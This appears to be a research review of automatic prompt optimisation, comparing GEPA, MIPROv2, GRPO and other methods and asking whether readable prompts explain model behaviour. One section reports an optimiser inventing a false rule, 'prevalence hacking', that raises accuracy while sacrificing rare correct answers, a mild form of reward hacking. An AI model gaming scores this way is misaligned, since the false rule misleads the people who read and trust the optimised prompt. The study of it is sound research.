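The current version of the GEPA paper covers six tasks. To answer a HotpotQA question or check a HoVer claim, a system must find several documents. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, PUPA is the privacy task, and AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math consist of maths problems. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, starting from simple prompts like the one-sentence search prompt for HotpotQA.

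The tests on Qwen3 8B also included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In these tests, it had 24,000 rollouts per task and used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the frozen model.

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
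|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average was 6 points above GRPO's. Its largest lead, reported in the abstract as "up to 20%", was 19 points on HotpotQA. The two document-finding tasks account for nearly all of the average lead. On the other four tasks, GEPA was ahead by less than one point on average, and GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025. GRPO may also have been a weak baseline, since it hardly improved HotpotQA and made IFBench slightly worse. Training all the weights gave a similar result, but Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts for GRPO.

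The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That count excludes the rest of the search, although nobody could have known at that point that it would find no better prompt. GEPA's total budget averaged 3,936 rollouts per task, about a sixth of GRPO's.

According to the abstract, GEPA also outperforms MIPROv2 by over 10%. Its average lead is 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 mini, so the 10% figure is correct only as a relative difference or for single tasks such as PUPA. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad raised it to 59.1. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B scored 62.0 on GPT-4.1 mini, higher than the prompts that any rival method optimised directly on that model.

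None of these comparisons includes a prompt that a person had refined. This matters most for HotpotQA, where the main instruction in GEPA's prompt was to look for what the first search had missed. The engineer who built the system could have written that instruction in one sentence.

### A simpler search with the same average

Chen reran GEPA with its published settings and reproduced its improvement over minimal prompts, with gains of 11.4 points on Qwen3 8B and 10.9 on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen then tested how much of this improvement depends on GEPA's optimisation procedure, using a control called DCPS. In DCPS, which works much like APE, the model writes each prompt from a few random training examples, without seeing any failures or revising earlier prompts.

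| Task (GPT-4.1 mini) | Starting prompt | GEPA | DCPS | Rollouts, GEPA | Rollouts, DCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
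| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The tie depends on Chen's decision to extend the DCPS run on HoVer to GEPA's budget after it scored only 45.7 with 620 rollouts. With the original HoVer result, DCPS would have averaged 59.6, achieving 9.4 of GEPA's 10.9 points with about 690 rollouts per task, less than a fifth of GEPA's budget. Most of the results are single runs, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

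GEPA's lead on HotpotQA is more convincing, because GEPA still led, though by less, when DCPS got six times as many rollouts. HotpotQA has several steps, so it may help to give the model the traces and let it work out which step failed. On LiveBench-Math, a larger DCPS budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

The DCPS prompts are also much shorter. For PUPA, they total 1,459 characters, compared with 6,074 for GEPA's, and the system using them scored 4 points higher. One DCPS prompt states a general rule for removing private details, whereas GEPA's prompts include exceptions drawn from training requests. Chen found that these exceptions did not carry over to the test requests.

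On AIME-2025, Qwen3 8B scored 27.3 with the starting prompt in GEPA's paper and 47.3 in Chen's. This 20-point difference is larger than any optimiser's gain on this task in either paper. It probably comes from settings such as how long the model is allowed to reason. Differences this large make absolute scores from different papers almost useless for ranking optimisers.

### Studies that found no gain

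Yang and Li tested qwen3.8-flash, a model that reasons before it answers, on financial analysis, contract extraction and maths. The unoptimised prompt scored 66.7%, 97.7% and 84.4% respectively. None of the four kinds of optimiser they tried produced a significant gain. GEPA, for example, added 0.2 points in financial analysis. One version of their own structured search, which started by applying fixed rules to the prompt, made scores much worse, and some financial analysis runs ended at about 13%.

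Optimising the prompt did not improve results on public benchmarks. The model solved all 60 AIME problems without an optimised prompt, which left no room to improve. On GPQA, GEPA proposed changes in 28 rounds and accepted none of them. On a set of very hard exam questions, every method got 2 or 3 of 30 right, including a GEPA prompt that had accumulated rules about chemical notation. Yang and Li conclude that optimisation can fix misunderstandings about format and instructions, but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for too short an output limit. When they limited output to 150 tokens, every optimiser scored around 15%.

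These results are weaker evidence than the phrase "headroom typology" suggests. By default, each search had 5 development examples, 8 validation examples and a budget of 8, while GEPA's own experiments used thousands of rollouts. The test sets for the three main tasks had 20 examples each. Yang and Li treat differences of up to one point as noise because same-day reruns varied by less than that, but rerunning the same 20 examples doesn't show how the prompts would compare on different ones.

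In one exception, optimisation still helped a stronger model. GEPA raised gpt-6's financial analysis score from 70.4% to 84.4%. (Yang and Li give the final score as 89.1% elsewhere, but their stated gain of 14 points matches 84.4%.) About 3.5 of the 14 points came from a section of the prompt that restated the judge's scoring rules, and the rest came from better task instructions.

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku. Of these 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt, and the share was higher with Amazon's Nova Lite. On one task, however, all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task improved, about 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks (65%) scored below the unoptimised prompt, and the overall figure of 49% would obscure how much the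 results depended on the task.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on six reasoning and fact-checking datasets, with 200 questions from each. The hand-written prompts, which were short and already specified the answer format, averaged 74.5%. When an optimiser revised these prompts after errors, the average was between 74.0% and 74.3%. Adding worked examples to the hand-written prompts raised the average to as much as 78.3%, although the differences between the best configurations on each dataset were not significant. The optimiser ran for only three rounds, so a longer search might have found better prompts.

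### What helped on chess puzzles

In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues tested six optimisers on eight models and ran three searches for nearly every pair, which is more repetition than in most studies. They split 1,118 puzzles evenly between training and testing. The model receives each position as text with a list of legal moves and must find every move of the solution. A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the new instructions. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved with the starting prompt and with three of the optimisers. An asterisk marks a significant gain. "Random examples" is a search that adds solved positions to the prompt without changing the instruction. SIMBA adds both solved positions and rules that a model derives by comparing successes with failures.

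| Model | Starting prompt | Random examples | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 8.8* | 9.3* | not applicable |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.8* | 10.4* | 9.4* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.3* | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.2* | 27.0 | 33.9* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | no new prompt | 31.5 | no new prompt |
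| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Lesort and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, but the six optimisers produced 14 significant gains in 43 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 2. The gains are real but mostly small, with a maximum of 7.6 points. Switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash would help far more than any optimiser did. It solved 55.4% with the one-sentence prompt, but each call cost about 54 times as much as a call to Flash Lite.

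Lesort and colleagues also had a language model sort the text of each model's winning prompts into chess advice, formatting instructions, examples and persona (such as telling the model it is a grandmaster). GEPA's winning prompts averaged between 2,109 and 3,626 characters and were mostly chess advice, with some formatting instructions and persona. SIMBA's were mainly examples and chess advice. The prompts that produced the largest gain, on Flash Lite, averaged only 930 characters, 78% of them examples and 22% chess advice.

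On Flash Lite, most of the improvement probably came from the examples. Random examples alone raised the score by 6.9 points, SIMBA's examples and advice together raised it by 7.6, and GEPA's longer instructions raised it by 0.7. A person can read a solved position, but it doesn't state a rule. The written guidance, which is easier to understand, contributed little. On DeepSeek, only GEPA's instructions produced a significant improvement.

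Prompts that raised one model's score often failed on another. The best prompt for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Jev picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, and its best prompt raised the scores of all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points. When Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against the chess engine Stockfish, the optimised prompts did not significantly improve the quality of their moves.

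### Why the results disagree

An optimiser can only pick the better of two prompts if the difference between them is larger than the noise in their scores. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, made this precise. Suppose there are N candidate prompts, and prompt n solves a question with probability pₙ. The optimiser samples M answers with each prompt and computes the share that is correct. The expected variance between the N observed scores is

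((N − 1)/N²) Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. The first term is noise from sampling answers, and the second is the real difference in quality between the prompts. With K questions, the noise also shrinks in proportion to K.

For example, suppose 16 prompts are each tested on 30 questions, with two answers per question, and every answer has about a 50% chance of being correct. The noise term is then (15/16) × 0.25/60, or 0.0039, which is a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the prompts' true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the second term is 0.0004, a tenth of the noise, and the winning prompt will usually have won by luck. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the second term is 0.01, and the search can usually distinguish good prompts from bad ones.

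Gao and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model to check its output against each constraint helps with most IFBench requests. The maths problems in AIME differ more from one another, so a prompt that helps with one may hurt with another, and the candidate prompts' average scores get closer together as more problems are included. On Qwen3-4B, GEPA accordingly raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1%, while the AIME-2025 score barely changed, going from 47.0% to 46.9%.

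There was, however, a better prompt for AIME. Gao and colleagues trained a prompt-writing model on just two problems, chosen because different prompts gave very different results on them, and accuracy on AIME-2025 rose to 54.0%. The resulting prompt tells the model to write down its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends. This pair of problems was the best of several small training sets. Others gave between 45.0% and 50.1%, and a smaller model gained less than 2 points. Still, the result shows that a search can miss a better prompt that exists. The searches of Yang and Li were too short to rule this out.

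Model strength explains some of the disagreement, but not in a simple way. GEPA's large gains came from GPT-4.1 mini and an 8-billion-weight model, while most of Yang and Li's null results came from a stronger reasoning model. In the chess study, the two models that wrote long reasoning before answering, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, did not improve significantly, perhaps because they already took the steps a prompt could recommend. But GPT-4o Mini, the weakest model, did not improve either, and gpt-6 gained 14 points in financial analysis. A prompt's advice may help only if the model is good enough to use it and does not already follow it.

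The starting prompt is probably the most important difference between these tests. GEPA and DCPS both gained about 11 points when they started from minimal prompts in systems with several steps, where there was a lot of information to add. The optimiser of Krazius and colleagues gained nothing when it started from prompts that specified the answer format for simple questions. But a worse start doesn't always lead to a larger gain. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. If an optimiser misidentifies why a prompt fails, it can keep the fault and add to it in later versions.

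### Prompts that people had worked on

Few studies include a serious hand-written prompt. Yang and Li wrote one for each of their three main tasks, and each scored within 0.2 points of the unoptimised prompt. This supports their view that rewording the prompt, whether by hand or automatically, could do little to improve the model's performance on these tasks. *MAGE* (2026) compared fixed prompts with optimisers that criticise and rewrite their prompts. With 30 training examples, a realistic number for a small project, well-designed fixed prompts beat all the optimisers. The choice of fixed prompt structure mattered more than the choice of optimiser.

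*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Spotify that uses a language model to turn each user's listening history into a written taste profile for recommendations. The team tried seven hand-written versions of the prompt and used language models to score the resulting profiles. Across the versions, factual accuracy ranged from 7.70 to 8.57 out of 10 and coherence from 6.46 to 7.98. The longest version scored highest on both, while a shorter one produced the most specific profiles.

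Fazelnia and colleagues then used MIPROv2 with a method for selecting worked examples. The resulting prompt had about 2,000 tokens, a third as many as the best hand-written one, and averaged 80.2% across the team's measures. They give no such average for the hand-written prompts, so the result shows that a much shorter prompt can do well, but not that it matches the long one.

The team also shortened a prompt of about 6,800 tokens with LLMLingua, a program that deletes the tokens that carry the least information. Halving the prompt barely changed factual accuracy (from 8.66 to 8.61), and every output was still valid. At a quarter of the original length, only 73% of outputs were valid. Much of a careful human prompt can therefore be unnecessary for the scores, like the padding in gibberish prompts. The team did not choose which prompt to deploy from these scores alone, because a profile can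 read well without improving recommendations.

### Prompts against edits to internal activations

Prompt optimisers compete with GRPO and other training methods, but researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal vectors, or activations, while it runs. The simplest method adds a fixed vector w to the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + αw

α sets the strength. One way to find w is to subtract the average activation for texts that don't contain a concept from the average for texts that do. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Another model then labels the features, and a researcher can increase a feature's activation to steer the output.

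*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting and finetuning on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer tested. The model had to respond to ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three measures, which were inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points gets 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. An edit therefore scores badly if it forces the bridge into every sentence but makes the answer less fluent.

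Prompting scored highest, followed by finetuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The only activation method that came close was Wu and colleagues' own, which learns a single direction from labelled examples. The test suits prompting because every concept came with a written description and the models had been trained to follow requests. It doesn't show which method would be best for a behaviour that nobody can describe.

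Methods that use activations, including the simple difference between average activations, did best at detecting whether a concept is present in a text. Wu and colleagues also say their own method has interpretability advantages over prompting. This kind of interpretability differs from readability. An instruction to mention the bridge is easy to read, but it doesn't indicate where or how the model represents the bridge, whereas a steering vector acts at a known layer and with a known strength.

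Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because of how it chose and labelled their features. When they used labelled data to select features, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA finetuning. That is a large improvement, but finetuning had scored below prompting in AxBench, so the result doesn't put sparse autoencoders ahead of a written instruction.

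## Whether a readable instruction explains the behaviour it produces

If a prompt reads "Classify the tweet as positive or negative" and the model does so, the sentence may or may not be the reason. Researchers began to test this around 2021 by giving models text that described the task wrongly or not at all.

### Templates that describe the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence implies another. Some contained a question that fit the task, such as whether the first sentence justifies the second. Others contained a question that didn't fit, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first or whether the text is sports news. A third group had an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds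 the stock becomes too strong." The rest joined the two sentences with no added text.

A model that followed the paraphrase template literally would perform badly. In one sample of 30 training pairs, 17 were implications but only one was a paraphrase. The model would correctly label that pair and the 13 pairs without an implication, or 14 out of 30.

With training examples, every model in the study, including GPT-3, did as well with the remark about fish stock as with a proper instruction. Results with the misleading templates were mixed, but each model did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one of the two kinds of wrong question. Models usually did far worse when the sentences were joined with no added text. The choice of answer words mattered much more than the template, and "yes" and "no" consistently worked best.

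Most of these experiments changed the model's weights, though, so the model could learn the task from the labelled examples with little help from the instruction. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed, but its prompt included 16 examples. Without any examples, most of the models performed barely above chance. The exception was T0, a family of models trained to follow hundreds of written prompts. The T0 model with 3 billion weights did no better with proper instructions than with misleading ones. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, was the only model whose accuracy differed between all the kinds of template.

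A newer experiment removes the examples and asks the model to go against its habits. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models the same question twice, once with a request for the correct option and once with a request for an incorrect one. They did the same with film reviews (report the opposite sentiment) and arithmetic (return twice the answer). Their failure rate covers only the questions that the model can answer:

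failure rate = P( reversed instruction still gives the correct answer | ordinary instruction gives the correct answer )

| Multiple-choice questions | Failure rate, 0.8 billion weights | Failure rate, 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE-M) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| School science (OpenBookQA) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

A model that picked one of the four letters at random would fail 25% of the time, so the smallest model was solving the questions as usual and ignoring the reversed instruction. Anyone who had seen only its answers to the ordinary instruction would have thought it was following instructions. The largest model followed the reversed instruction almost every time. But on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model with 27 billion weights failed more often than the one with 9 billion.

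The early result therefore doesn't hold for a reasonably large current model given a simple, explicit instruction. It may still hold for small models, which many companies run on phones and other devices. The experiment covers one model family and one short instruction at a time, so it doesn't show that a model will obey every rule in a long list.

### Examples with the wrong labels

A worked example in a prompt seems to show the model which label to give similar inputs. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models use examples this way. They put 16 examples in each prompt, replaced the correct labels with random ones, and ran six language models on up to 26 datasets. Performance fell by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

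Random labels are a mild test when there are two possible labels, because half of them will be right by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J (6 billion weights) lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples. On multiple-choice questions, it kept 97% of the benefit of having examples.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered most models' performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how the two are laid out together. *When Demonstrations Fail*, a 2026 study of models that process audio, is consistent with this. It found that shuffling the labels did not affect how well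 those models kept to the required output format.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated the result with random labels but also found a setting in which labels matter a great deal. The prompts contained eight short descriptions of animals, each labelled "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights recognised a new dog at most 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence that models treat the labels in the prompt as the only possible answers.

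This failure is less serious than it sounds. The correct answer to every test item was the one label missing from the examples, and a person who saw eight "cat" labels in a row might also decide that the answer is always "cat". Even with balanced labels, four of the six models scored only 51% to 60%, where chance is 50%. The main experiments used models without instruction training. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, the usual chat formatting reduced the gap to 18 points.

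It is less clear whether models can learn flipped labels from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models did so on some tasks, including models with little more than a billion weights. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) links the ability to attention heads that suppress the usual meaning of the label words. In one model family, this suppression grew stronger as models followed flipped labels more.

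Correcting one wrong label in a prompt may therefore have no effect on the model's behaviour, while deleting the only remaining example of a label may change it a lot. Neither effect is obvious from reading the examples.

### Layout

Even prompts with the same wording can produce different results. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten layouts and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst. Across the open models they tested, the median difference was 7.5 points and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. In a separate test of GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

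The gap between the best and worst of ten layouts is larger than the difference a user would normally see between two. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 7.5 points means that two layouts picked at random differ by a little under 3 points on average. That is still enough to reverse some comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B were at least 2 points apart, a change of layout put the trailing model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

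Some of the sensitivity that later studies measured comes from how the answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared 12 templates on seven models and six benchmarks. The templates led models to phrase the same answer differently, and programs that looked for an exact string marked some correct answers as wrong. Much of the sensitivity disappeared when a language model judged the answers instead. The *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), based on 140,000 outputs from four models, also found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer.

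Scoring can't explain everything, however. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities the model gave to the allowed answers, a method that doesn't require extracting an answer from generated text. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between examples can change accuracy by 30 points. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), changing how a multiple-choice question labels its options, for example from letters to Roman numerals, significantly lowered the accuracy of instruction-tuned models. Stronger models may be less sensitive to format. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML found that GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5 but was still affected.

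Deleting an instruction to test its effect also changes the length and layout of the prompt, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the score then drops by 3 points, the drop might have little to do with what the instruction meant.

### Optimising a prompt on wrong answers

When an optimiser such as ProTeGi or TextGrad revises a prompt, the new rules appear to be learned from the training data. Daniel Melcer and colleagues tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving the optimiser wrong answers to learn from.

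They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role and three datasets: GPQA, a set of logic puzzles called Web of Lies, and problems with invented arithmetic operators. Each run had 30 training questions and ten revisions. The false answer was the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for the puzzles, and the true answer plus a random number from −10 to 10 for arithmetic. In the unvalidated setting, which had 30 runs per configuration, the optimiser always kept its latest prompt. In the validated setting, which had five, it wrote three candidates at a time and replaced the prompt only if one scored higher on separate questions.

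Melcer and colleagues made four comparisons on each of three datasets, with and without validation and with two ways of revising the prompt. Training on wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy on the test questions in any of the twelve comparisons. When they continued for 100 revisions on consistently wrong answers, the prompts still did not lead the model to reproduce those answers.

Finding no significant loss is informative only if the study could have detected one. Suppose wrong answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 times its standard deviation across runs. A single comparison would detect this loss 79% of the time with 30 runs per configuration, but only 12% of the time with 5. The unvalidated results are therefore reasonable evidence against a loss this large, but not against a moderate one, and the validated results are hardly any evidence against either. In an exploratory test,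 wrong answers in the validation set did lower accuracy on arithmetic, but the effect was barely significant.

Removing the answers altogether had a clearer effect. In the unvalidated runs, accuracy on the logic puzzles was significantly lower with no answers than with correct ones. This is surprising, since one would expect false answers to do more harm than missing ones. One possible explanation is that the model often answers "unknown" for every character. A random answer will nearly always differ from that, so even a false answer leads the optimiser to discourage that response.

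This fits the explanation that Melcer and colleagues consider most likely, which is that the optimiser mostly adds general instructions, such as to reason step by step, not to conclude "unknown", and to stay within the length limit, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without any data raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic. It seems to have lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles, since the test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.9995. Feedback from examples was clearly better there, so the examples do contribute something. But a reader who finds a rule in an optimised prompt can't assume that the training data supported it.

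### A false rule that raised accuracy

One of the prompts for Web of Lies shows how an optimiser can arrive at a false rule. In these puzzles, characters make claims about who is lying, and the model has to determine whether three of them tell the truth. "Unknown" is correct when the clues don't settle the matter, but this is uncommon, and the model is usually wrong when it answers "unknown".

The prompt did particularly well and came from a run in which a second language model, the critic, scored the answers from 0 to 100 without seeing the correct ones. Melcer and colleagues traced its central rule back through the run:

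1. In one batch of three puzzles, the model answered "unknown" for every character.
2. For one of the puzzles, the critic claimed that Raymond, Murphy and Sima all tell the truth and gave the answer a score of 0. In fact, the clues don't determine the status of one of the three.
3. The next call to the language model, which had to suggest how to improve the answers, concluded that all the puzzles had unique solutions.
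4. The following call recommended that the prompt should emphasise this.
5. The revised prompt stated, after the word "IMPORTANT", that "These puzzles are designed to have definitive answers".
6. Two revisions later, "IMPORTANT" had become "CRITICAL" and the puzzles were "ALWAYS designed" that way.

To find out what made the prompt work, Melcer and colleagues divided it into eight sections, then tested it with each section removed and each section alone, running every version five times. The third section, which contains the false rule, stood out as affecting accuracy. They call the effect "prevalence hacking" because the prompt improves accuracy on the common answers by sacrificing accuracy on the rare one. It is related to reward hacking, but milder.

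A hypothetical example shows how the false rule can raise the score. Suppose that the correct answer to 10 of 100 puzzles is "unknown". With an honest prompt, the model gets those 10 right but gives up too early on many of the others and solves 60 of 90, for a total of 70. With the false rule, it solves 80 of the 90 but gets all 10 "unknown" puzzles wrong, for a total of 80. If the correct answer to half of the puzzles were "unknown", the same success rates would produce a total of about 83 with the honest prompt and about 44 with the false rule.

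However, the ablation doesn't isolate the false rule, because deleting the third section also removed useful advice and left versions of the rule elsewhere in the prompt. The useful advice included assuming that a character lies and checking whether this leads to a contradiction. The closing paragraph repeats the claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, and the seventh section says much the same about the characters in the question. Some further evidence suggests that the rule itself was responsible, although it comes from prompts that also differed in other ways. When the optimiser had access to the correct answers, it usually wrote softer instructions, such as to try several approaches before answering "unknown". The model often followed these only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

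The rule probably describes the behaviour faithfully, in that the text discourages "unknown" and the model avoids it, but the reason given in the rule is false. A reader who knows the puzzles could spot this on first reading, but other readers would probably believe the reason, especially after seeing the score go up.

### Requirements that stay in the text

In a deployed product, a prompt usually contains requirements that the optimiser's score does not measure, such as citing sources or keeping answers short. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether these requirements survive optimisation by GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and statistical tests in a tagged version of their code before the main runs.

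The starting prompt for HotpotQA required the model to respond with only a single JSON object, cite only paragraphs it had been given, answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the context was insufficient, and use at most 20 words for the answer. The prompt for SQuAD 2.0, another set of questions about given passages, had the same requirements except the one about citations. The optimisers could rewrite the whole prompt, but they were scored only on whether the answer matched the correct one.

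With nine runs per dataset, there were 63 cases of a requirement that could survive or disappear. Its key phrase was still in the final prompt in 61 of them. Yet in 27 of those 61, the model broke the requirement more often than it had with the starting prompt. An auditor who compared the two prompts would have found the requirements intact. (The check only looked for the phrase, so it would have missed a later sentence that weakened or contradicted it.)

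Han and Kim traced the model's apparent carelessness about citations, length and unanswerable questions under the optimised prompts to a single cause. They became suspicious because the three kinds of violation rose and fell together across the runs. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before producing the JSON object, but the experiment limited every response to 200 tokens. All 1,629 responses with no usable JSON object were exactly 200 tokens long, and the scoring program counted each of them as a violation of every requirement that applied to its content. These responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations.

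They then ran the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA | Limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No usable JSON object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net change in citation violations (points) | 200 | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
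| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Unanswerable questions marked as such | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

The longer limit removed nearly all of the apparent damage, and MIPROv2 went from the worst of the three optimisers to the best. Whether the model seemed to obey the prompt's requirements therefore depended on a limit that those requirements don't mention. Han and Kim did this analysis after seeing the results, and it covers one task model, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

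The model still broke one requirement, which was to return the JSON object "and nothing else". With the longer limit, it wrote reasoning before the object in 26% to 62% of its responses. It had also broken this requirement before optimisation, when over 90% of its responses to the starting prompt failed the strict format check, mostly because it put code formatting marks around the object.

When the search gave a score of zero to any response that broke a requirement, the share of strictly valid JSON responses from GEPA's prompts rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, while the share of correct answers fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad's valid JSON rose less and its accuracy fell more, while MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt. For GEPA and TextGrad, the instruction had a much stronger effect on the format once the score enforced it. A reader could not have predicted from the wording alone how strictly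 the model would follow it.

### Estimating the effect of individual edits

Testing every sentence of a long prompt takes many runs, so it would be useful to learn from edits that optimisers have already made. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (May 2026), Gong and Wen compared thousands of consecutive prompts from optimisation runs and recorded what each edit added and how much accuracy changed.

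A plain average would be misleading, because optimisers don't make edits at random. Suppose that an optimiser adds a reminder such as "make sure to check your work" to 8 of 10 low-scoring prompts and 2 of 10 high-scoring ones. Suppose also that the reminder has no effect, and that accuracy then falls by 5 points for every low-scoring prompt and rises by 1 point for every high-scoring one. Prompts with the reminder change by an average of (8 × −5 + 2 × 1)/10 = −3.8 points, and prompts without it by −0.2, so the reminder appears to lower accuracy by 3.6 points.

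Gong and Wen correct for this by weighting. If T indicates whether the edit added the feature, and X describes the prompt before the edit, each pair gets the weight

w = P(T) / P(T | X)

This gives more weight to pairs in which the optimiser did something unusual for that kind of prompt. The estimate is the weighted average change with the feature minus the weighted average change without it. In the example, each of the two struggling prompts without the reminder counts four times as much as each of the eight with it, and the reverse holds for the healthy prompts. Both averages are −2, so the false effect disappears.

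The correction only works under three assumptions:

- *Consistency.* The recorded change in accuracy has to be the one that this kind of edit produces. This is doubtful if "adds a reminder" covers many different sentences.
- *Positivity.* Every kind of prompt must have some chance of receiving the edit and some chance of not receiving it.
- *Exchangeability.* Among prompts with the same X, whether the optimiser made the edit must have nothing to do with how accuracy would have changed anyway.

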